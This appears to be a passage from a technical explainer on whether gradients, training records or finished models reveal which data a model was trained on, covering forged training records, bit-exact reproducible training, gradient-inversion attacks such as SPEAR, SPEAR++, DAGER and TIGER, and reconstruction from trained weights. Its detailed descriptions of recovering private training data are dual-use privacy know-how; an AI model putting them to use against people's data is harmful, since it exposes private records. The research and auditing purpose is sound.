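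Suppose the gradients of individual examples have a total variance of 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, so that σ² is 0.0001. If the tolerance equals LeNet's measured bfloat16 error, the bound is informative only for batches of more than about 92,000 examples. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁸, the batches must have more than four trillion examples. Guaranteeing a 99 per cent chance of success over 1,000 steps would require batches about 100,000 times larger than these.

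The bound gives no guarantee for smaller batches, but the typical distance between the updates from two random batches is about √(2σ²/b). For batches of 1,000, this is 0.00045, or about 45,000 times the error from an honest run of LeNet in 32-bit arithmetic. At ordinary batch sizes, a company therefore can't expect another randomly drawn batch to pass.

The theorem also requires both datasets to come from the same source. If a company trained on novels and claims to have used encyclopedia articles, the two sources will generally have different average gradients. Larger batches then make the false claim easier to detect, because random variation shrinks while the difference between the averages remains. The theorem is more relevant to a company that wants to deny using one particular photograph and has many others from the same collection.

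### Small tolerances and small volumes

The volume bound of Dixit and colleagues describes what happens as the tolerance shrinks. For a single example with d numbers, such as the pixels of an image, the volume of acceptable substitutes is at most proportional to

ε^((d−r)/2)

under mild regularity conditions and for small enough ε.

Here r is the number of independent directions in which the data can change with little effect on the gradient. (Formally, it counts the small singular values of a matrix that describes how the gradient varies.) The more of these weakly identified directions there are, the weaker the bound. If an image has 784 pixels and r is 84, the exponent is 350, so making the tolerance ten times smaller makes the bound 10³⁵⁰ times smaller. If r is 782, the exponent is 1, and the same change makes the bound only ten times smaller.

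The earlier pair of inputs, 3 − t and 3 + t, illustrates the division by two. For that pair, a tolerance of ε allowed changes as large as √ε, or ε to the power ½. Where the gradient responds in proportion to the data, the allowed changes are proportional to ε itself, so the volume shrinks faster. Dixit and colleagues show that for linear regression the volume eventually shrinks like εᵈ.

This result and the large-batch theorem can both be true because they concern different limits. The large-batch theorem fixes the tolerance and lets the batch grow, while the volume bound fixes the batch size and lets the tolerance shrink. The same two limits arise in the simpler problem of how often the average of random numbers drawn between 0 and 1 is close to 0.5.

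| Required closeness to 0.5 | One number | 10,000 numbers | 100 million numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 3% | 99.9% |

A match becomes almost certain toward the right of the table and rarer toward the bottom. A tolerance 100 times smaller requires 10,000 times as many numbers for the same chance of success, as in the formula for q.

As with the altered digit batches, a company can calculate a substitute instead of drawing one at random. Take a linear regression with two inputs, both weights equal to 1 and no bias. For the input (1, 2) with label 1, the prediction is 3, the error is 2, and the gradient is 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4). The input (2, 4) with label 5 has a prediction of 6 and an error of 1, so its gradient is also (2, 4). The input (0.5, 1) with label −2.5 gives the same gradient. Any positive scaling of the input has a label that makes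 the gradient match.

These exact substitutes form a curve, which has no volume in the three-dimensional space of two inputs and a label, yet anyone can construct as many of them as they like. Dixit and colleagues argue that data constructed this way would not look like real data, and that an auditor could detect it with statistical tests.

That defence is persuasive for labels such as −2.5 in a dataset where every label is 0 or 1. It works less well when the dataset contains near copies, such as two photographs of a product taken a second apart, because both might look ordinary. *zkUnlearner* (2025) found that swapping an example for its closest neighbour of the same class becomes highly effective when the neighbour is a "gradient replica", one that produces almost the same gradient. The probability bounds of Dixit and colleagues assume a smooth distribution of data, which limits how tightly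 examples can cluster, so they are of little use for a collection full of near copies.

### Should an auditor accept any error at all?

An auditor could avoid many of these problems by setting the tolerance to zero, but researchers disagree about whether that is reasonable. Baluta and colleagues consider only an auditor that tolerates no error. According to Suliman and colleagues, the argument for this is that a computer with the original software, hardware and random seeds will repeat exactly the same operations, so any error is a sign of foul play. In a talk, Baluta presented the work as a way for courts to settle copyright disputes "beyond reasonable doubt".

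Suliman and colleagues reply that an auditor often doesn't have the original hardware, and that some error is unavoidable without it. They accept that zero tolerance is possible with that hardware and may be necessary for high-stakes uses such as medical models. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* goes further and assumes that no auditor can use zero tolerance. Its conclusion that a training record can't prove an example's absence depends on that assumption.

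The measurements support both sides of the argument, since deterministic settings removed the error on the same card but not on a different one. The strict view also works only if the company used deterministic settings during training. If it left auto-tuning on, as most developers do for speed, even the original machine may not reproduce the checkpoints.

The choice also affects what an auditor can prove. Baluta's parity test, described in the previous section, can show that no two batches from a pool have exactly the same gradient, but it guarantees only a tiny difference between them. In the tests with 26 binary digits after the point, the guaranteed difference is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in one entry of the average gradient for a batch of 64. At a learning rate of 0.01, that difference changes a parameter by about 2 × 10⁻¹², thousands of times less than LeNet's honest error. The real differences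 may be much larger, but an auditor who allows for ordinary noise can't rely on the test to rule out substitutes.

### Training that gives the same bits everywhere

Since 2025, several groups have worked on removing the noise. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish determinism (getting the same result every time on the same machine) from reproducibility (getting exactly the same result on different kinds of machine). An auditor without the original hardware needs reproducibility.

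The most direct approach is to fix the order of every operation. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that rewrites common machine-learning operations so that different chips add numbers in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, on 400 billion tokens (word fragments). They also forced all chips to round products the same way and treat tiny numbers as zero, and computed each random number directly from its position in the sequence and the seed. Anyone can replay any training step, bit for bit, on an NVIDIA or Apple graphics chip or an ordinary processor.

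Open-1B's training software ran 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than a standard, well-optimised version. Partly for that reason, the developers trained Open-1B on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, which did better on standard tests.

A fixed order isn't always enough, because chips from different manufacturers can round intermediate results differently in low-precision arithmetic. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids intermediate rounding. On the three-digit computer, whole numbers whose absolute values total less than 1,000 can be added in any order without rounding, so every order gives the same answer. Similarly, the numbers in 4-bit training have so few digits that the hardware's normal sums are usually exact. CertiSum checks whether each result is guaranteed to be exact and recomputes exactly any that isn't. Where the check would rarely succeed, it uses exact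 routines from the start.

Rhyner and colleagues used CertiSum to train an 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA cards, using one card or four. Every loss and the final parameters matched bit for bit across these setups. Without CertiSum, the losses on AMD and NVIDIA cards differed from the first step onward, typically by about 1 per cent and at worst by 20 per cent.

The overhead depends on how much the method keeps the same. The figure for NVIDIA's Megatron Core, a widely used training library, comes from the comparison by Rhyner and colleagues.

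| Method | Exact match across | Reported extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, deterministic mode | repeated runs with the same setup | 2% |
| CertiSum | AMD and NVIDIA cards, and different ways of dividing the work | 12–61% for larger inputs |
| Open-1B | NVIDIA and Apple graphics chips, and ordinary processors | 420–580% |

The percentages are only a rough guide because CertiSum is compared with the same 4-bit training without exact sums, and Open-1B with standard 16-bit training. CertiSum's runs were also short and used at most four cards. Still, getting matching results across manufacturers no longer has to take several times the resources of ordinary training. Leading developers have adopted at least part of the idea. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, is deterministic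 from end to end.

With exact replay, an auditor can set the tolerance to zero even without the original hardware. This would exclude near matches and even some substitutes that are perfect in theory. The altered digit batches, for example, matched the original updates only to about 10⁻⁷. To pass, a forger would need a substitute that also rounds to the same checkpoint. The order of examples within a batch doesn't matter in exact arithmetic, but it can also change the rounding, so the company must record it.

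Rounding can also hide differences. Near 0.05, stored weights are about 4 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so at a learning rate of 0.01, two gradient entries that differ by much less than 4 × 10⁻⁷ will usually produce the same stored weight. An exact match between checkpoints therefore doesn't prove an exact match between gradients. A developer also has to choose reproducible arithmetic before training begins. For a model trained without it, the auditor will usually still need a tolerance, and can best keep it small by replaying the steps on the same type of hardware and software that the developer used.

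## How well can the data be reconstructed from a gradient?

Even if only one batch could have produced a gradient, an auditor still has to find that batch. Wang and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-complete even for a single example, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But if the network starts with a fully connected layer that has biases, recovering a single example usually takes only a division.

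Nearly all the evidence comes from research on federated learning, where the attacker is usually the server that collects the participants' gradients. Some attacks search for inputs that produce the observed gradient, while others solve a layer's equations algebraically.

### Searching for inputs that match

A search starts with random noise in place of the missing images. The program computes the gradient that this noise would produce at the known parameters and measures its distance from the observed gradient. It then adjusts every pixel slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats these steps thousands of times.

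In the model with two parameters, a successful search for three inputs could end anywhere on the circle of batches that give the same gradient, depending on its random start.

Early reconstruction attacks improved quickly. Eltaras and colleagues recount that the first, in 2019, accurately reconstructed up to eight small images from simple networks, and that by 2020 Geiping and colleagues had recovered small images from batches of up to 100. In *See through Gradients* (2021), Yin, Mallya and colleagues recovered detailed photographs from batches of 8 to 48, using gradients from ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. Their method assumed that no two photographs in a batch had the same label.

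Attacks have been less successful under more realistic conditions. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, conclude that this kind of search is unlikely to recover images from modern, performance-optimised networks, even at batch size one. All three object detectors they tested also resisted the attack under normal training settings. Their conclusion doesn't cover attacks that use a model of what the private images are likely to look like.

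To find out why searches fail, Valadi and colleagues gradually changed an uninformative starting image into the true one, and checked at each stage whether a step towards the true image reduced the mismatch more than random steps of the same size. If it doesn't, a search has nothing to guide it. For one detector, the mismatch varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ along the whole path, so attacks using ordinary 32-bit arithmetic failed because they needed more precision. An auditor who saw only the failed attack might wrongly conclude that the gradient contained no useful information.

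Researchers often score reconstructed images by their peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. For pixel values from 0 to 255, 20 decibels means a typical error of about 25, and 100 decibels means an error of about 0.0025, so rounding would restore the exact picture. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks vision transformers that developers adapt by training small added matrices. At batch size four, its method raised the score of an existing search from 12.1 to 21.0 decibels, cutting the typical error from about 63 to 23. The gains were smaller at batch sizes of 16 and 32.

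### Solving the equations with SPEAR

Algebraic attacks can be far more accurate. *SPEAR* relies on the zeros that ReLU creates in the error signals. To see why the zeros help, suppose a batch contains two pictures, (10, 20) and (30, 10), and six units are each on for at least one picture.

| Unit | On for | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Weight gradient ÷ bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
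| 1 | first picture | (10, 20) | 1 | (10, 20) |
| 2 | second picture | (−60, −20) | −2 | (30, 10) |
| 3 | both | (100, 50) | 4 | (25, 12.5) |
| 4 | first picture | (−30, −60) | −3 | (10, 20) |
| 5 | both | (50, 50) | 3 | (16.7, 16.7) |
| 6 | second picture | (30, 10) | 1 | (30, 10) |

The attacker can't see which pictures turn on which units, but can infer this from the last column. Every unit that is on for only one picture returns exactly that picture, so each picture appears twice, while the mixtures generally differ from each other.

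In a batch of 20, hardly any unit is on for just one picture, so SPEAR looks for groups of units that are all off for the same picture. It works as follows:

1. The program splits the weight gradient into a product of two tables, L and R, where L has a row for each unit and 20 columns. The true error signals are weighted combinations of L's columns, but the attacker doesn't know the weights.
2. It picks 19 units at random and finds the combination of L's columns that is zero at all of them. If one picture happens to switch off all 19, this combination gives that picture's error signals for the whole layer, apart from their scale.
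3. It discards combinations with too few zeros. A correct one is zero at about half of all units, whereas a wrong one is usually zero only at the 19 chosen units.
4. From the remaining combinations, it selects 20 and works out which pictures they imply. It then swaps combinations in and out until the zeros agree with the units that those pictures would switch off.

The bias gradient provides the scale, as described earlier. SPEAR needs no labels and makes no assumptions about what pictures look like.

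The second step is the slow part. The chance that some picture switches off all 19 chosen units is about 20 in 2¹⁹, or 1 in 26,000, and the attacker needs a success for every picture. A batch of 16 takes about 180,000 draws on average, and each additional picture roughly doubles that number. By the same formula, a batch of 100 would take more than 10³⁰ draws.

In each of five tests, including one with photographs of 720 by 720 pixels, SPEAR recovered 99 per cent of batches of 20, taking under three minutes per batch. Its reconstructions of ImageNet photographs scored 124 decibels, compared with 19.6 for the search method of Geiping and colleagues. With 200 units per layer, the success rate fell to 63 per cent at a batch size of 24, because more batches exceeded the limit of two billion draws.

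### What SPEAR++ changed

*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random draws with a guided search for combinations that contain many zeros. Counting zeros does little to guide the search, because a slight change to a combination rarely creates another zero. The search therefore minimises the sum of the absolute values while keeping the combination's length fixed. For example, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have length 1, but their absolute values sum to 1 and 1.42, so minimising the sum favours the combination with a zero.

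The table shows the best reported results for small colour photographs.

| Method | Units per layer | Batch size | Batches recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR | 200 | 20 | 99% |
| SPEAR | 200 | 24 | 63% |
| SPEAR++ | 200 | 30 | 25% |
| SPEAR++ | 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| SPEAR++ | 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| SPEAR++ | 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| SPEAR++ | 4,000 | 210 | 77% |

The computing time no longer appears to grow exponentially with batch size. But for each layer width, recovery fails above a certain batch size, and this limit seems to grow slightly more slowly than the width. Li and colleagues, who treat the on-off patterns as a problem from cryptography, estimate that the computation needed for their own exact method grows roughly as the ninth power of the batch size, so doubling the batch would multiply it by about 500.

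Both versions of SPEAR need a fully connected layer with ReLU. In a convolutional network, such a layer usually comes late, so the attacker recovers only the inputs to that layer and must then search for pictures that produce them. In one such test with batches of 16 photographs, SPEAR recovered the layer's inputs almost perfectly but the photographs only approximately.

### Recovering text word by word

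A language model's tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, and the model represents each one by an embedding, a list of d numbers. This makes text harder to recover by gradual adjustment, because a point halfway between two embeddings usually isn't the embedding of any token. But the attacker can test every token in the vocabulary.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov et al., 2026) describes how the earlier method DAGER reconstructs data from a gradient. The gradient of the first attention layer (the part of the model that combines information from different tokens) is built from the embeddings in the batch. If the batch has fewer than d tokens, DAGER can normally use this gradient to find the flat space that contains all their embeddings.

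Suppose each embedding has three numbers, with "cat" at (1, 0, 1) and "sat" at (0, 1, 1). The gradient from a batch with just these two words reveals the plane in which the third number is the sum of the first two. If "dog" is (1, 1, 1), it lies outside the plane, so the attacker can rule it out. An absent word at (1, 1, 2) would lie in the plane by accident, but this is unlikely when the embedding dimension d is much larger than the number of tokens.

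The attacker also has to put the tokens in order. In models that write text from left to right, the internal representation of each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker can therefore feed a candidate opening through the first layer, test the result against the second layer's gradient, and extend the opening one token at a time.

DAGER accepts or rejects each token by a strict threshold, so slight noise can make it reject correct tokens. Kalikman and colleagues' method, TIGER, instead adjusts an embedding until it fits the spaces revealed by 15 layers as closely as possible, then picks the nearest token. They tested both methods on Gemma-3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, using sequences of 16 tokens. The scores below measure the overlap between the recovered and true tokens, with a maximum of 100.

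| Sequences in the batch | DAGER, no added noise | TIGER, no added noise | DAGER, slight noise | TIGER, slight noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 0 | 97.4 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 98.9 | 0 | 89.8 |
| 4 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 0 | 92.9 |
| 8 | 85.8 | 92.2 | 0 | 83.9 |

Here "slight noise" means random changes of about 10⁻⁵ to each gradient entry. Storing the gradients in bfloat16 also reduced DAGER's score to 0, but TIGER still scored 94.5 for four sequences. The gradient therefore still contained most of the text, and DAGER failed because of a weakness in its method.

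The scores leave out the last token of each sequence, because the gradients that these methods use don't identify it. The model is trained to predict each next token, and nothing follows the last one, so its embedding has no effect on the loss. (It is still the correct answer for the position before it, so other parts of the gradient may reveal it.)

Larger batches remain difficult to reconstruct. *MineGrad* (2026) attacks language models fine-tuned by training small added matrices. It recovered 98 to 100 per cent of tokens in batches of 8 sequences, but only 42 to 52 per cent in batches of 64. Methods like DAGER and TIGER reach their limit once a batch contains about d different token representations, because their flat space then fills the whole d-dimensional space and every word in the vocabulary passes the test.

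### What assumptions about natural images add

Most image searches also give higher scores to candidates that look natural. The simplest rule favours pictures with similar neighbouring pixels. Yin and colleagues also required the network's internal averages to resemble those of ordinary photographs. Other methods search only among pictures that an image generator can produce.

These rules can produce a single sharp image even when many images fit the gradient. In the earlier three-pixel example, (10, 20, 30), (0, 30, 20) and 29 other valid images gave the same gradient. Suppose a program picks the smoothest candidate, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. It will always return (10, 20, 30), even when the true image was (0, 30, 20).

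If most real pictures are smooth, such a program will often be right, and a researcher who compares its output with the originals will report a high success rate. That rate shows that the smoothness rule suits those pictures, but not that the gradient ruled out the other 30 candidates. Valadi and colleagues make the same criticism of attacks that rely on learned assumptions about images, because readers can't tell from the reported results what came from the gradient and what came from the assumptions.

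Someone without the original data also has trouble telling which reconstructions are right. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, point out that people can judge whether a picture looks plausible, but a table of ages and incomes is much harder to judge. They argue that an attack that recovers 10 per cent of records is much less useful if the attacker can't tell which records those are.

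One response is to repeat the search from different random starts and trust whatever stays the same. When Yin and colleagues did this, the reconstructed pictures had similar content but differed in position and detail. Such differences are a useful warning, but the runs can also agree on a wrong answer. In the three-pixel example, every run would return (10, 20, 30) because they all apply the same smoothness rule.

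Similar problems arise with text. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes a recent method, *SOMP* (2026), that uses a language model to help propose candidates and keeps the few whose gradients best fit the total gradient. Some of the wording in a fluent sentence from such a method might come from the language model. To use the sentence as evidence, an auditor would need to show that other plausible sentences don't fit the gradient equally well.

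### Choosing the parameters

An observer who chooses the model's parameters can make the batch much easier to identify. Wang and colleagues prove that their method, described earlier, can then recover the inputs and labels from a single gradient. For a network with one hidden layer, the observer gives every output weight the same value and draws the incoming weights at random.

Deeper networks normally scramble the inputs before they reach the last hidden layer, but the observer can set the earlier layers to pass the inputs through intact. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the observer uses two units for each input value x, one computing ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x). Subtracting the second from the first gives x. For example, if x is −3, the units output 0 and 3, and the difference is −3.

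Diana and colleagues use chosen parameters to separate the examples directly. Suppose a batch contains three people with incomes of 20, 35 and 50. The observer sets one unit to switch on for incomes above 30 and another for incomes above 40, with the same effect on the output. The first unit's gradient covers the people earning 35 and 50, and the second's covers only the person earning 50. Subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves the contribution of the person earning 35, and division reveals that person's whole record.

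If two people had incomes between 30 and 40, the division would return a mixture of their records. Diana and colleagues add an algebraic test for whether a slice contains exactly one person, so the attacker knows which reconstructions are correct. If a slice contains more than one, the attacker chooses new thresholds in the next round to divide it further.

Someone who can choose a model's parameters before a gradient is computed can make the gradient reveal more about the data. Similarly, an economist who can set a tax at random can trace the demand curve without waiting for rainfall to shift supply enough. But an auditor who looks at past training must use the parameters the model had at each step. The auditor could ask the company to compute a new gradient at more revealing parameters, but a company that has named a false batch can compute the new gradient from that batch too.

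### Measuring how unusual an example's gradient is

Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Quantifying Information Disclosure During Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, propose a score for how much training reveals about each example. If gⱼ is the gradient of example j at one step, its gradient uniqueness is

gⱼᵀ S⁺ gⱼ, where S = Σ gₖgₖᵀ, summed over all the other examples in the pool.

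S measures how strongly the other gradients point in each direction, and S⁺ is its inverse, or its pseudoinverse if S has no inverse. Suppose a model has two parameters and the other gradients are (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1). S then has 8 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An example with gradient (2, 0) scores 4/8 = 0.5, while one with gradient (0, 2) scores 4/1 = 4. The second scores higher, even though the two gradients are equally long, because the other gradients are weak in its direction.

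Abdelghafar and colleagues argue that an example's total score over all steps limits how much anyone can learn from the final model about whether the example was in the training data. The limit holds for any attack but depends on two assumptions. The first is that the batch gradients have roughly the same entropy (a measure of unpredictability) as normally distributed ones. The second is that no example's gradient points even partly in a direction that the others don't cover.

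The second assumption often fails in large models. If the other gradients were (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the gradient (0, 2) would be completely distinctive, but the formula would give it a score of 0 because the pseudoinverse maps directions missing from S to zero. Baluta's parity test gives a conclusive result only when the gradients in a pool are linearly independent, which means each lies partly outside the directions covered by the rest. So the bound doesn't apply to the checkpoints where Baluta ruled out exact matches.

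The score still predicted how well attacks worked in experiments. Across four combinations of model and dataset, membership inference attacks succeeded more often on examples with higher scores. In two tests that reconstructed typical members of a class, classes with higher scores produced pictures closer to real training examples, with correlations of −0.90 and −0.96 between score and distance. For the defence tests, Abdelghafar and colleagues measured each parameter separately because S is too large to invert in big models.

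Removing the highest-scoring 10 per cent of examples from a set of small photographs and retraining the model lowered a membership attack's score from 0.73 to 0.51, where 0.5 is random guessing. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 81 to 71 per cent.

An auditor could use the measure to choose which examples to investigate first. It can't prove that any of them were used, because a high upper limit doesn't mean that an attack will succeed.

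### From these experiments to an audit

Auditors will usually face larger batches than these experiments used. Diana and colleagues report that searches do much worse on ImageNet batches of more than 256 images, and SPEAR++ handled batches of about 200 images only with 4,000 units per layer. One training step for a large language model can include millions of tokens, far more than the few thousand numbers in each embedding, so the test that rules out words one at a time would not rule any out.

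Developers also rarely save a checkpoint after every step. The difference between two saved checkpoints combines many gradients, most of them computed at parameters the auditor never sees. With LeNet and batches of 50 digits, saving a checkpoint only every second step doubles the number of unknown pixel values, so the unknowns outnumber the equations, as they do for a single batch of 100.

Repeated data make reconstruction easier. In one test of SPEAR++, the model made 15 passes through the same 150 pictures in batches of 30, for a total of 75 steps. SPEAR++ recovered 92 per cent of these sets from the total change to the model, though by a looser standard that allowed a typical pixel error of about 14.

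Most large models are also trained with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which scale each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients. On Adam's first step, a parameter with a gradient of 0.5 and one with a gradient of 0.001 move by almost exactly the same amount, so the auditor can recover little more than the signs of the gradients from the checkpoints. Dividing a weight's change by a bias's change then gives about 1 or −1 instead of a pixel value. The auditor therefore needs Adam's running averages as well.

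Some developers add noise to gradients to protect privacy. SPEAR++ still succeeded 88 per cent of the time, by the looser standard, on batches of 150 pictures with noise about a tenth the size of a typical gradient entry. With noise of 10⁻³ per entry, TIGER scored 71 on a single 16-token sequence but only 19 on a batch of eight. Moderate noise can therefore leave private data exposed while preventing an auditor from establishing the exact batch.

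## Do the full training record and the final model settle the dataset?

A full training record may cover thousands of steps, and most examples appear in it more than once. This gives the auditor many more chances to catch a false statement than a single update does. How much the extra steps help depends on whether the company must name the same examples each time.

### What a second step adds

In the one-parameter model from the first section, the company trained on (1, 1) and (3, 1), which moved w from 0 to 0.20. Using (2, 1) twice would have done the same. Suppose the company takes a second step with its two examples. At w = 0.20 their gradients are −0.8 and −1.2, so the average is −1 and w moves to 0.30. With (2, 1) twice, w would have moved to 0.32. An auditor who knows that both steps used the same batch can therefore rule out (2, 1) twice.

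If the company may name a different batch at each step, it can hide (3, 1), the example it had no right to use. At w = 0.20, (2, 1) and (3, 1) happen to have the same gradient, so a batch of (1, 1) and (2, 1) also moves w to 0.30. The company can therefore claim that it used (2, 1) twice in the first step, then (1, 1) and (2, 1) in the second. The second step gives the auditor another equation, but it also adds another unknown batch.

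A third step with the same two examples would expose the lie, because no other batch moves w from 0.30 to 0.35. Extra steps can therefore help even when the company is free to change its account, but here only because the update from one step is enough to identify its batch.

The 60,000 MNIST training images contain about 47 million pixel values. One pass with LeNet, in batches of 100, takes 600 steps and supplies about 37 million equations, which is too few. A second pass brings the total to 74 million, but this meets the order condition only if both passes used the same images. If the images differed, the second pass also adds 47 million unknowns. Late in training the parameters may barely change between passes, so many of the new equations will nearly repeat old ones.

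Reusing a batch can also remove ambiguities that depend on a coincidence in the parameters. The 76 pairs of cat pictures were interchangeable because the hidden unit's two weights were equal. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the first step changes those weights from 0.01 each to 0.01375 and 0.01875. Shifting brightness from one pixel to the other now changes the unit's output, and at the second step only the true pair among the 76 gives the recorded gradient.

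An auditor can require the same examples in every pass if the company has declared a fixed list and each pass uses every entry once. Many developers crop or flip pictures at random before each use, so the auditor would also need the random seeds to work out which version of a picture was used in each step.

Dixit and colleagues analyse a company that replaces every appearance of the original example with the same substitute. For strongly convex losses (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and small enough learning rates, they prove that the final parameters change by less than the gradient mismatch at the substitute's first use. But they assume that the two gradients also stay close at every later appearance, which is the difficult part. In linear regression without a bias, two examples have the same gradient at every parameter value only if they are identical or exact negatives,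 such as (1, 2) labelled 1 and (−1, −2) labelled −1. Pixel values can't be negative, so images have no substitute that matches at every parameter value.

More than one dataset can still fit the record when the company trains on whole batches. The earlier example's four images with interchangeable labels give the same logistic regression gradient under either labelling, whatever the parameters are, so the auditor would learn no more from a million steps than from one. This holds only if all four images are in the same batch every time. If the company trained on them one by one, the first step would reveal the first image's label.

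### Datasets that can produce the same records

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* gives a general definition of interchangeable datasets for fixed starting parameters and a fixed training procedure. A dataset D′ forges another dataset D if, for every record that training on D could produce, someone can keep all the checkpoints and replace the batches with ones from D′ so that every step still passes replay within a tolerance ε. The two datasets are forgeable if each forges the other.

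With zero tolerance, two datasets are forgeable exactly when they can produce the same sequences of parameters. If they are forgeable, swapping the batches in a record leaves its checkpoints unchanged, so each dataset can produce every sequence the other can. Conversely, if they can produce the same sequences, every record from D has the same checkpoints as some record from D′, and swapping in that record's batches gives the forgery.

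Zero-error forgeability is an equivalence relation, so it divides all datasets into separate classes. Every dataset is forgeable with itself, the definition treats D and D′ alike, and if D is forgeable with D′ and D′ with D″, then D is forgeable with D″. This last property can fail when the tolerance is positive, because two errors that are each within the tolerance can add up to one that exceeds it.

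This is close to what Koopmans and Reiersol meant by observational equivalence, with the dataset corresponding to the structure and the sequence of checkpoints to the observed variables. But they compared probabilities, whereas the definition here compares only which sequences are possible. If a company trains on one example at a time, a dataset with two copies of A and one of B can produce the same sequences as a dataset with one copy of A and two of B, but not equally often. The paper lets the forger choose how often to draw each batch, which can make the frequencies match too.

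An auditor who knows that two datasets aren't equivalent may still be unable to tell which one the company used. In the one-parameter model, a dataset of (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) can move w from 0 to 0.30 in one step, but the same dataset without (3, 1) can't, so the two aren't equivalent. Yet both can produce the two-step record 0, 0.20, 0.30. The auditor therefore needs to know whether another dataset could have produced the one record they have.

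### Why parameters can't show that a model has forgotten

Exact unlearning means retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted example. Approximate unlearning takes less compute, because it only adjusts the existing parameters until they are close to what retraining would have produced. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* argues that the definition of approximate unlearning contradicts itself. If a dataset without the example could have produced the model's current parameters, the model already satisfies the definition without any adjustment.

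Training on all four images together produces exactly the same parameters under either labelling, but only one labelling includes the white image as an A. If we judged only by the parameters, we would have to say that the model has both learned from that example and forgotten it.

A training record alone doesn't prove that a company retrained its model without an unwanted example. Computer scientists designed proof of learning, which relies on such a record, to show who had trained a model. A thief with only the finished model would have to invent a whole plausible record, but a company that pretends to have retrained already has a genuine one and has to change only the steps that used the unwanted example.

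Forging may still take a lot of computation. For each forged step, the paper's method draws M random batches and keeps the one with the closest update, which takes M gradient computations. On MNIST with batches of 1,000, retraining without the photograph takes 60 gradient computations per pass. Hiding the photograph means forging one step per pass, so trying more than 60 candidates for that step takes more computation than retraining. Forging saves computation only when the dataset is large compared with the number of candidates, but it also lets the company keep its existing model.

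The paper concludes that unlearning makes sense only as a property of the procedure the company followed. A company can offer auditors only evidence that it carried out a particular algorithm.

Suliman and colleagues reply that the practical demonstrations relied on loose tolerances. With substitutes from a pool of only 1,000 images, for example, the forged steps had errors of up to about 10⁻⁴, and the paper never compared these with the differences between honest replays, which are usually much smaller. This weakens the claim that companies can already forge records at will, but the definition based on parameters still fails, because one exact counterexample is enough to refute it.

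### Working back from the finished model

Outsiders often have only the finished model and no training record. For LeNet, that gives them 61,706 parameters to determine 47 million unknown pixel values, so the order condition fails by a factor of more than 700. The parameters also depend on the starting values and the batch order, which outsiders may not know.

Even so, researchers have recovered training images from finished models. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) exploits a regularity in how certain ReLU classifiers train. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the software keeps training long after the network has classified every example correctly. The parameters keep growing, but their direction settles down. In the limit, after rescaling, they satisfy

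θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ),

where Φ is the network's output and the λᵢ are weights that are never negative. The finished parameters are thus a weighted sum of gradients from individual examples, and an investigator can search for inputs and weights that add up to the right total. There is one equation per parameter, so a large network with a small training set can have more equations than unknowns.

Only the examples closest to the boundary between the classes have positive weights, and the rest drop out of the equation. Even a perfect solution could therefore not reveal the full dataset or show that a particular picture was absent.

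*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to networks trained on 5,000 examples, five times the previous maximum. It left convolutional networks and full-sized image datasets for future work.

The parameters alone may not explain this success. In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove that without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many training sets satisfy the equation. Their main construction splits one example into two. For a linear classifier with two parameters and no bias, the equation is θ = Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ. If the training set is the single point (1, 1) with label +1, the parameters settle at (0.5, 0.5), with a weight of 0.5 on the point. (A real training set would contain both labels, but the arithmetic is the same.)

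The points (2, 0) and (0, 2), each with label +1 and weight 0.25, give the same parameters. So do (12, −10) and (−10, 12), and the points can be moved apart in this way without limit. The model outputs 1 for all of these points, so the investigator can't use its output to tell which ones were in the training data. If inputs had to be whole numbers from 0 to 2, the second pair would be impossible but the first would remain.

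Refael and colleagues show that the same splitting works in ReLU networks, as long as the new points activate the same units as the original and receive the same classification. Two examples that activate the same units can also be merged into one. In a two-layer network, false training sets can be arbitrarily far from the true one if the training images leave some direction of the input space unused, as when a corner pixel is black in every digit.

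Those distant sets would contain corner pixels far outside the range from 0 to 255, so the theorem doesn't decide what happens once the investigator insists on valid images. The paper's experiments suggest that the range does much of the work. On artificial data, searches that began at different distances from the origin all satisfied the equation about equally well (final scores between 330 and 332), but they ended further from the true data when they began in the wrong range. With small colour photographs, adding 0.5 to every pixel value before training left only vague traces of the originals in the reconstructions. Adding 5 made the attack fail. (The original pixels ran from 0 to 1.)

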